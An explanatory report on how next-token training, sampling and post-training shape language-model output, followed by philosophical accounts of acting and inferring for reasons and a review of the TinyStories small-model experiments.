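# How next-token training produces text that can be judged right or wrong, and whether reasons guide it

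## How a language model is trained and how it produces text

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing and then adjust it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. People judge its output much as they judge one another's writing. They consider claims true or false, proofs valid or invalid, and advice decent or indecent. This makes the text normatively evaluable, meaning that it can be judged by some standard. But the first and largest stage of training uses none of these standards and scores the model only on how well it predicts the next piece of text.

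How can such training produce text that meets the standards as often as it does? And does a model ever give an answer because good reasons support it, or does it only produce text that good reasons happen to support? Philosophers and engineers disagree about the second question. Many of their arguments depend on details of how models are trained and produce text, so this report explains those details first.

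### Tokens, parameters and attention

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common word such as "keys" is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has about 128,000. A model's context is the tokens available to it when it makes a prediction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a context of up to a million tokens.

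A neural network computes the prediction from the context. It is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These start out random, and training adjusts them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token.

The dominant design for the calculation is the transformer. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 7,168 numbers per vector and 61 layers. The vector for "bank" starts out the same whether the text is about rivers or money. In each layer, an operation called attention then mixes in information from other tokens. In the standard version, the model scores how relevant every earlier token is to each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted average of the earlier tokens' information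 to the token's own vector. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that attention lets a nearby "river" help determine which kind of bank the text is about. Each layer also processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how researchers test models with openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. A model would favour "are" if it tracked the structure of the sentence, but "is" if it matched the verb to the nearest noun. Modern models do well on such tests across many constructions. When experimenters erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal vectors, its agreement got worse, so the model had been using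 that information.

### The training objective

A basic rule of probability splits the probability of a whole text into a chain of next-token probabilities:

P(text) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact and requires no assumptions about language. A model that gives a probability for each next token therefore assigns a probability to every possible text, including texts nobody has written.

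Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns from a large amount of human text, uses this chain. At each position, the training software computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The losses summed over a text equal minus the logarithm of P(text), so lowering their sum is the same as making the text more probable.

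Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The keys to the cabinet", and that the model scores "are", "is" and "was" at 2, 1 and 0. To turn these scores into probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by their total, a step called softmax. The results are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the text continues with "are", the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.408. If it continues with "was", the loss is 2.408.

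The training software next computes the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each score. For this loss, a token's entry in the gradient is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if that token is the one that occurred. With "are" as the actual token, the gradient is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). Training moves against the gradient, so the score for "are" goes up and the other two go down. Subtracting the full gradient from the scores would bring them to 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090, raise the probability of "are" to 0.772 and reduce the loss to 0.258.

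In a real model, the scores cannot change freely, because the parameters produce them. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the loss, and the software then changes every parameter slightly. Before each change, the software averages over many positions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training averaged over as many as 94.4 million tokens at a time, out of 33 trillion in total.

The averaging explains what the model learns. Suppose writers follow this opening with "are" nine times in ten and with a mistaken "is" the tenth time. The average gradient is then the model's probabilities minus these frequencies, and it is zero only when the two match. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces what people write, including their mistakes. Truth plays no part in the calculation, so a common falsehood affects the scores in the same way as a common truth. This is why Keshet (2026),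 in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, stresses that the objective encodes regularities of language use and not truth conditions. A model may still need to learn a good deal about the world to predict text well, but the objective rewards that knowledge only where it improves the prediction.

### From probabilities to text

In autoregressive generation, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the context. The software usually samples, meaning it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the raw probabilities in the example, it would pick the ungrammatical "is" about one time in four.

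Developers therefore often adjust the probabilities before the draw. The software can divide every score by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps and makes the most likely token even more likely. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. If that level is 0.9, "are" is not enough on its own at 0.665, but "are" and "is" together reach 0.910. The software then drops "was" and divides the remaining two probabilities by 0.910 so that they sum to 1.

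| Method | "are" | "is" | "was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Top-p at 90% | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top token every time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A user or developer can switch off the random draw by always taking the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. The same prompt then leads to the same text, although in practice rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. DeepSeek wrote special software to rule out these differences. Greedy decoding does not guarantee the most probable text as a whole. If one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the pair has probability 0.30. Another opening token with probability 0.4 and a continuation at 0.9 gives 0.36, but greedy decoding misses this pair because it takes the 0.6 token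 first. Whether the random draw has any bearing on choice is a philosophical question for later.

Pretraining and generation differ in the context the model receives. In pretraining, the earlier tokens always come from the human text. If the model puts most of its probability on "is" where the text has "are", it incurs a loss, but the next prediction still starts from "The keys to the cabinet are". This is called teacher forcing. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a mask sets the attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, so no position can use the token it has to predict. One pass through a document can then produce a prediction and a loss at every position. In generation, each token the model samples is added to the context, so if it samples "is", every later token depends on that "is". The basic procedure has no step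 for deleting a token, so the model can correct a mistake only by writing more. Experiments with small models help explain why the output still stays coherent over many sentences.

The model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation. Only the context grows, and it holds the user's messages and the model's replies as a single sequence of tokens. Any apparent learning within the conversation comes from the context alone. Türkoğlu cites a factual quiz on which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with some worked examples before the question. GPT-3's developers left open whether the examples taught the model a new task or helped it recognise one from its training.

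### Post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may write four more questions, as on an exam paper. Millière and Buckner call such a model "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Post-training turns it into an assistant, traditionally in three stages.

The developers first collect prompts paired with good replies and train the model to predict the replies, using the same loss as before on different data. This is called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system that preceded ChatGPT, labellers hired by OpenAI wrote many of the replies.

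The next stage trains the model on people's preferences. About 40 labellers ranked alternative answers from InstructGPT, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters towards answers with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Türkoğlu reports that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.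 For the largest InstructGPT model, training on example answers and preferences together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

In the last stage, the tasks have answers that a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes this as a change of judge, from a learned model of people's taste to a program. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the checker scores each 1 or 0. If two answers out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing score is 0.75 above the average and each failing score is 0.25 below it. Leaving refinements aside, each token in a passing answer receives the gradient from the "are" example multiplied by 0.75, and each token in a failing answer receives it multiplied by −0.25, which makes that token less likely. If all eight answers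 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to this kind of reinforcement learning, improved its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. This method requires amending two earlier statements about training. Correctness now enters the training signal, at least in whatever form the checker can test. Keshet's remark that sampling plays no part in training holds only for pretraining, since reinforcement learning trains the model on its own sampled answers.

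Some developers still run the three stages in this order. The Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the main 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training, including repeated trial runs. Late in base training, they mixed in instructions with answers, and examples of chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A base model trained this way has already had some practice at being an assistant before post-training begins.

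Several reports from 2026 describe a different method, in which developers train a set of specialist models and then combine them. DeepSeek trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. It used more than ten of these experts as teachers for a single student model. The student wrote its own answers, and at every token the training moved its probabilities towards those of the relevant expert, a technique called on-policy distillation. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with the language model itself, which grades answers against a written rubric and is also trained as a grader through reinforcement learning.

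*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same final step with twelve specialists, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) with two, one for long practical tasks and one for alignment. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes merging specialists by combining their weights directly, then training on another round of example answers to close gaps found in testing. Its developers chose separate specialists partly because different teams could train them on different machines, without having to keep one mixed training run stable.

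### Why a released model is no longer a pure predictor of human text

After pretraining, a probability of 0.6 for some continuation is an estimate of how often human text would go on that way. After post-training, it no longer is. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal result, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 0.6 and a polite one 0.4, the reward model scores the polite one 2 points higher, and β is 1. The polite answer's probability rises to 0.83, which reflects both how often people write such answers and how much the raters liked them.

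Measurements show this shift. Researchers often express prediction quality as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The loss of 0.408 in the example corresponds to a perplexity of 1.5. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), pretrained models predict human text about as well as their own output, as one would expect if the two came from the same distribution. Instruction-tuned models predict their own output very well and human text much less well. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared models directly with their base versions and found that perplexity rose by more than 4 points for Llama-7B-Chat and by nearly 3 for OLMo-7B-DPO, though the post-trained models got better at predicting conversational phrases. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that stories from instruction-tuned models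 also varied much less in meaning than stories from their base models.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tracked the change across training stages. They asked models to pick options at random in stated proportions, 200 times per task, and measured how far the picks were from those proportions, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo-2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, the average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Further training alone does not seem to cause the increase. The base version of another model, Qwen2.5, scored 0.203. A version trained on trillions more tokens without instructions scored slightly better, at 0.168, while the instruction-tuned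 version scored 0.540.

The base models were also poor at picking at random, and people who try to do it have favourites too, so a poor score does not by itself show that a model departs from human behaviour. But the collapse onto one answer can be extreme. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. On some tasks its leading option was more than 14 points ahead in score, which means odds of over a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

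Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 imaginary respondents, asked for each one's answers to 100 opinion questions, and compared the totals with those from real American respondents. The distance between the two sets of totals was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when they asked the same model what share of the public would choose each option. The model still had much of what it had learned about human opinion in pretraining, but the answers it gave one at a time no longer added up to the proportions found among the public.

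## What it takes to be guided by reasons

Post-training makes a model more likely to give answers that raters prefer or that a program accepts, so more of its answers are right by some standard. This doesn't settle whether the model gives an answer because of reasons that count in its favour. Philosophers asked the same question about people and animals long before language models existed, and they disagree about how much being guided by reasons requires.

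### Wrong readings and mistakes

Suppose a thermometer shows 15 degrees in a 20-degree room. The reading is wrong, but the thermometer hasn't made a mistake in the way a nurse does when misreading it. The nurse can see the error when a colleague points it out, and can take more care next time. The thermometer can do neither, so its owner recalibrates it or throws it away. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, similarly treats a faulty thermostat as something to repair rather than morally condemn.

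A thermometer's reading can be wrong because people built the thermometer to show the temperature. Evolution can also set a standard of correctness. Millière and Buckner discuss a state in a frog's nervous system that flies usually trigger but bees sometimes do. If the state stood for whatever triggers it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state stands for what selection shaped it to detect, so the frog's state is wrong when a bee triggers it. A learning process or a designer's intentions can also set the standard. Since standards of correctness have many possible sources, knowing that an output can be wrong tells us little about what produced it.

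A person's digestion can also be good or bad, as Boghossian (2018) notes in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, but people hold her responsible for it only indirectly. They can hold her directly responsible for her reasoning, because when she infers a conclusion from a premise, she makes the premise her basis for believing the conclusion. They can ask whether that basis is good and blame her if it is not. Valaris points out in *What Reasoning Might Be* that critics can call a bad inference hasty or biased. Misreading the emotion on someone's face is more like falling for an optical illusion, because people cannot see how they arrive at such judgements.

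### Having a reason and acting for it

Here, a reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an answer or an act. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that being why she did it. Davidson made this point in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). To adapt one of his examples, James wants to please his mother and knows that going to church would please her. He goes, but only because he hopes to meet a friend there. Pleasing his mother was a reason to go, but his operative reason, meaning the consideration that produced the act, was the chance to meet his friend.

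An output conforms to reasons if the reasons support it, whatever brought it about. A producer is guided by reasons if it gives the output because the reasons support it. Valaris describes a case in which someone's conclusion conforms to reasons without being guided by them. Tom believes that certain spots on people's faces are the mark of a demon, and that anyone with the mark will soon die. He sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so they do support the conclusion. Tom's forecast agrees with the medical evidence, but his belief is unjustified because he based it on the demon. New information could reveal the problem. For example, a cure for the disease would lead a doctor, but not Tom, to revise the forecast.

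### The right sort of cause

For Davidson, a person's reason for an action consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson argued that such reasons cause actions, whereas many philosophers of the time thought that they explain actions only by fitting them into a familiar pattern. For example, a driver's raised arm makes sense to an onlooker who learns that he is signalling a turn. Davidson replied that the driver might have had every reason to signal and yet have raised his arm for some other purpose. His action would still fit the pattern, but he would not have raised his arm because he wanted to signal. Davidson took that "because" to be causal.

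Ten years later he showed that being caused by a person's desire and belief is not enough to make an action intentional. In an example he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire and belief caused the death he wanted, though it seems odd to say that he killed his victim intentionally. David Armstrong had suggested that, for an action to be intentional, events must unfold roughly as the person reasoned they would, which might exclude this case.

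Davidson then described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief gave him reason to let go and caused his hands to loosen, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right kind of chain is, so his account remains unfinished. An operative reason has to be a cause, but finding that a consideration caused an act does not show that it worked as a reason.

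### What the process would do if the reasons changed

Part of the problem in the climber's case is that even a strong reason to hold on would have made no difference to his shaking hands. They would have shaken just the same if his partner had shouted that he could reach a ledge in ten seconds. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base an account of moral responsibility on comparisons of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the mechanism, which is the process that actually led to the act, such as deliberation or a reflex. To be responsible, a person acting from that mechanism must recognise reasons across a range of possible situations, in a pattern that makes sense. Someone who would turn down a concert ticket at £100 because of the price, but would pay £200, does not show such a pattern.

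Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to react to reasons, but this requirement is weaker. There only has to be one possible situation in which the mechanism would respond to a sufficient reason to act differently. If they required more, nobody who knew better and did wrong anyway would be responsible. They add that some of the reasons must be moral and that the mechanism must be the person's own.

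Fischer and Ravizza focus on the mechanism because of a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous. In one such case, a man makes up his own mind how to vote, but a hidden device would have forced the same vote if he had wavered. He could not have voted otherwise, but the device never switched on. Fischer and Ravizza hold his actual deliberation fixed and ask how he would have voted if it had included different reasons. Davidson also thought that something depends on the person in such cases, since a vote forced by the device would not have been intentional.

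### What makes a step an inference

People judging a text often judge the steps from one claim to the next, and philosophers disagree about what separates inferring from merely having one thought after another. Boghossian imagines a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", next thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought sets off the second, but he does not infer the second from the first. Under Boghossian's Taking Condition, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

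The taking need not be conscious. Someone who has learned to unlock a phone goes through the steps without thinking about them, and recalls them only if something goes wrong. Boghossian thinks tacit takings guide quick inferences in a similar way. One sign of them, he thinks, is that people can always put "so" before the conclusion. His condition would also explain why nobody can jump straight from the axioms of arithmetic to a distant theorem that follows from them, since nobody can see in one step that the axioms support it.

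In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require much less. The mind only has to make the step by a formal rule built into its architecture. Modus ponens, for example, turns any thoughts of the form "P" and "if P then Q" into the thought "Q", whatever P and Q are about. The thoughts must have parts arranged in a structure, like the words in a sentence, because the rule operates on that structure. The thinker doesn't have to believe the rule or know about it.

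Inferences and associations also change in different ways. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. They would still associate bananas with yellow, because an association fades only when the two things repeatedly appear separately.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which Reverberi and colleagues showed people a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. They then flashed p for 50 milliseconds between masking images, too briefly for people to notice it. This made q easier to process, but flashing q did not make p easier to process. An association formed by seeing p and q in the same sentence should work in both directions, so the result favours the view that people applied a rule, without consciously judging whether p supported q.

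The account is hard to refute from behaviour alone. A rule counts as built in if it describes what the system would do without interference, for instance from another mental system or a blow to the head. A mind could therefore have the rule and still break it often. Without separate evidence of what interfered, we can learn little about whether it has the rule by counting its errors. The rule also need not be a good one. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that a mind might have a built-in rule for going from "Q" and "if P then Q" to "P". The resulting inferences would be bad but would still count as inferences.

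Cameron Buckner holds that the minimum requirement for rational inference is flexible judgement of similarity, rather than the use of formal rules. Gottlieb and colleagues retell his example of lions that have learned when to hunt giraffes. A giraffe's kick is dangerous, but a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick. A lioness who sees a giraffe there judges the scene similar to earlier ones and attacks, though she would leave the same animal alone on firm ground. Her judgement can be wrong, for example when the sand is slightly too thin to trap the giraffe and she cannot see the difference.

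Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum see two different kinds of process. Buckner's standard still excludes rote recall. According to Millière and Buckner, a language model would meet it only if it used procedures that carry over to new cases, rather than just reproducing memorised input-output pairs.

### Answering for what one says

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom start from conversation. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that to credit someone with knowledge is to treat her claim as one she can justify. Brandom compares a speaker with a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may respond to red things as reliably as any person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that calling a ball red rules out calling it green.

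In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes an assertion as a move that changes the speaker's obligations to others. Someone who says that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured, loses the right to call it green, and has to give reasons if a listener challenges her. The other speakers keep track of this, much as players keep score in a game.

Drawing on Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that a committed person must be ready to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and ready to try to do better. A commitment differs from a mere tendency, since someone may tend to scroll compulsively through social media without thinking that she ought to. Someone may also do too little about climate change while remaining committed to doing more. Breaking a norm is therefore weak evidence that a person lacks a commitment, and how she responds to having broken it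 is stronger evidence.

### The regress, and the case of animals and infants

The Taking Condition may lead to an infinite regress. Suppose a woman believes that Socrates is human, and that if he is human, he is mortal. To infer that he is mortal, she must take these beliefs to support that conclusion. Valaris considers what follows if her taking is a belief in a general rule, roughly that anyone entitled to believe "P" and "if P then Q" is entitled to believe "Q". The rule does not mention Socrates, so she has to apply it to him. She reasons that if she is entitled to her two beliefs, she is entitled to conclude that he is mortal, and that since she is entitled to them, she is entitled to that conclusion. But this is another inference by modus ponens, which requires another taking, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll published a version of this puzzle in 1895.

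Boghossian replies that people can act on a general state without inferring anything from it. For example, a tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball comes to her left, she hits a backhand without any reasoning in between. Boghossian also thinks that in basic cases, people come to take premises to support a conclusion through a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and that this impression does not rest on an earlier inference.

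Others change the taking condition or give it up. *Inference and the taking condition* treats taking as an aspect of believing, not as a separate belief. Wright (2012) and Smithies would both drop the condition. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference.

The tennis reply seems to stop the regress, but it brings Boghossian closer to his rivals, because a tacit state that guides a step without anyone consulting it looks much like a built-in rule. Their remaining disagreement is about control. Boghossian thinks that a person who infers could have done otherwise, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it hard to imagine someone who attends to "P" and "if P then Q" without distraction and yet decides not to conclude "Q".

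Demanding accounts also leave out creatures that seem to reason. The piping plover, a small shorebird, feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It stops doing this for a particular animal once it learns from experience that the animal is harmless. Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning, because the bird combines what it perceives with stored information. Boghossian does not, because he doubts that animals control their thinking in the way responsibility requires. He also sets machines aside, because people hold the designers, builders or users responsible instead.

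His account does include young children, because he conjectures that they grasp the idea of one thing following from another at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish how things look from how they are. That would exclude infants who cannot yet speak, whom Buckner designed his own account partly to include. Melis, in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, looks for a middle ground in an unreflective kind of taking.

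Some of this dispute is about which question to ask. Boghossian says he is stipulating a notion of inference, the one that matters for judging how rational a person is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum aim to describe how minds move between thoughts, and they leave aside whether those moves justify anything. A creature could therefore make inferences in their sense without being open to the judgments of rationality that concern Boghossian.

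### Five tests

A system can satisfy one account and fail another, so it helps to check each requirement separately. The accounts yield five tests, though none of these philosophers proposed them as a set.

| Test | What it checks | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The output changes when the reasons change, and not when irrelevant features do | Fischer and Ravizza; also Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, and Buckner |
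| Cause | An internal state that carries the consideration produces the output | Davidson; also Boghossian |
| Generality | One procedure works across different contents | Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum; Buckner in a looser form |
| Report | The stated reasons match the operative ones | Boghossian in part; Sellars and Brandom in part |
| Commitment | The producer notices conflicts with its earlier claims and repairs them | Sellars and Brandom |

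The entries for Report need a qualification. A stated reason is the consideration someone offers as her ground. Sellars and Brandom want speakers to be able to offer one, and Boghossian wants a reasoner to be able to become aware of why she moves from one belief to another. We need Davidson's distinction to add that even an excellent stated reason may not be the reason why someone believed or acted as she did.

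The tests also don't check for beliefs and desires, which Davidson requires and which some philosophers deny that a language model could have. A thermometer passes two of the tests in a thin sense, because its reading follows the temperature whatever the colour of the walls, and the expanding liquid inside it produces the reading. A pass means more when the test covers a wider range of situations.

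An ordinary inference from *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) can illustrate all five. A woman, here called Ana, wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. She concludes that they are wet and puts on boots.

**Sensitivity.** If Ana learns that the sound in the night was a neighbour's sprinkler, she puts on ordinary shoes. If she hears about the rain on the radio instead of remembering it, she still puts on boots, because the streets are wet either way.

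**Cause.** Ana might wear boots every Monday, in which case she has a belief about the rain, but it isn't why she wears them. Nobody can remove a single memory from her to find out, so the evidence has to be indirect. Experimenters can intervene directly on a neural network, as they did when they erased a model's information about singular and plural. Millière and Buckner describe a similar check for errors. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If resetting the internal state that seems to mark the subject as plural corrects the verb, that is good evidence that the state caused the error.

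A deviant causal chain could still pass this test. The thought of rain might upset Ana so much that she grabs the nearest footwear, which happens to be her boots. Requiring sensitivity to reasons helps exclude this case, because in that state she would have grabbed sandals if they had been nearer.

**Generality.** Ana also knows that if today is a public holiday, the bank is shut, and that today is a public holiday. If she concludes that the bank is shut, she may have applied the same procedure to different material. But she could have learned each link separately, so invented content makes a better test. Someone might tell her that if the blicket is on, the dax is open, and that the blicket is on. If she can then say that the dax is open, she cannot be relying on a link she already knew.

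**Report.** When a friend asks why she is wearing boots, Ana says that it rained. That is true, and it is a good reason to wear them. But if she put them on to show them off because they were new, her answer is wrong about why she wore them. Judging her report therefore takes some evidence about what led her to put them on, however sensible her answer sounds.

**Commitment.** Later that morning Ana tells her son that the chalk drawing he left on the pavement will be fine. He reminds her that she said the streets were wet. She might take back what she said about the drawing, or explain that it is under a porch and stayed dry. Either way, she accepts that what she says now has to be consistent with what she said before. If she repeated both claims and saw no problem, she would fail this test, even if each claim had been reasonable on its own.

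## Small models that learn to write coherent stories

A text can be checked for contradictions only if it keeps to one subject for more than a sentence or two. In early 2023, small language models could rarely do this. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in versions with up to 1.5 billion parameters, often repeated itself or drifted off the subject. The models might have been too small, or their training data might have covered too many subjects for a small model to learn. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research distinguished between these explanations by keeping the models small and simplifying the data. Eldan told Quanta Magazine that he got the idea after reading a story to his daughter.

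### The TinyStories experiment

For *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a large collection of short stories using words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Without varied prompts, these models produced very similar stories. Eldan and Li therefore asked for each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 words, and often a feature such as a plot twist or a bad ending. They then trained models with about 1 million to 80 million parameters on the stories.

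Each model wrote ten completions for each of about 50 story openings, many of which stopped mid-sentence. GPT-4 marked the completions out of ten, as if a pupil had written them.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
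| GPT-2, 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

In one story opening, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and a park ranger sees that she is stuck. In the smallest model's continuation, Lucy offers to help the ranger, and the two go to the park to have fun. The sentences are mostly grammatical, but they don't mention the ladder. In the 2.5-million-parameter model's continuation, they climb up the ladder and arrive at the bottom. In the 28-million-parameter model's continuation, the ranger lifts Lucy safely to the ground.

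Eldan and Li concluded that grammar comes first, then consistency, then creativity. They rescaled the grades so that the worst model scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 1. On that scale, the 28-million-parameter model scored 0.91 for grammar, 0.87 for consistency and 0.74 for creativity. The smallest model scored 0.41 for grammar, but its creativity score (0.33) was slightly higher than its consistency score (0.27), which doesn't fit the order. Eldan and Li call the finding suggestive.

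The number of layers mattered too. A model with 21 million parameters but only one layer produced decent sentences and got some facts right, yet it failed every prompt in a set that tested whether it could keep track of the context. In its version of the ladder story, "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy."

### Copying, and the limits of narrow data

A small model might write coherent stories by reciting its training data. To check, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories short, had models complete them, and compared the new endings with the originals and with the rest of the collection. Most sequences of four or five words in the new endings appeared nowhere in the training data. They also trained a model on stories preceded by instructions, but left out every example that combined a plot summary with a list of required words. The model could still follow both kinds of instruction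 together. Eldan and Li could not rule out that the models reuse abstract plots from the training data and change all the details.

Small models can learn to write coherent stories without childlike language, though many readers credit that language for the result. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) generated a second collection with the same story structure but vocabulary for college-educated adults. Models of up to 33 million parameters learned to write coherently from it just as well. The repetitiveness of the data, measured by the number of different short word sequences in it, did predict success. Web text is about as hard to read as the adult stories but far less repetitive, and small models trained on it wrote much less coherently than the web text itself.

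The small models' skill was also narrow. On openings like those in its training data, a 33-million-parameter model scored about as well for coherence as Llama-3.1-70B, which is about two thousand times larger. The smaller model's scores fell sharply on openings from most other collections. GPT-2's poor grades in the table are partly due to a similar mismatch between training and test text, since it had learned from web pages and Eldan and Li tested it on nursery stories.

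Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found that 59% of the original stories contain the phrase "once upon a time". They made a more varied collection and trained models with 1.25 million to 35 million parameters on it. These models outscored one of Eldan and Li's models with 68 million parameters. Part of the gain came from a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens suited to the stories. With the same data and design, replacing GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with the smaller one raised the coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100. Repetitive data therefore makes coherence easier to learn, but a small model can learn from more varied stories if the rest of its design suits them.

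### Why keeping track lowers the loss

Writers usually remember which characters are in a scene, what they are writing about and what they have already argued. Later words therefore depend on earlier ones, and a model that learns this dependence predicts better. Suppose a story has two characters, Lucy and Tom, and the next token is "Lucy". A model that doesn't track who is speaking might give each name a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.693. A model that tracks the speaker might give "Lucy" a probability of 0.9, which cuts the loss to 0.105.

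If this happens ten times in a 200-token story, the total loss falls by 5.88, and the story becomes about 357 (1.8¹⁰) times as probable. But the average reduction is only 0.03 per token. Grammar affects nearly every token, so a model with little capacity gains more by learning grammar first. This probably explains much of the order that Eldan and Li found.

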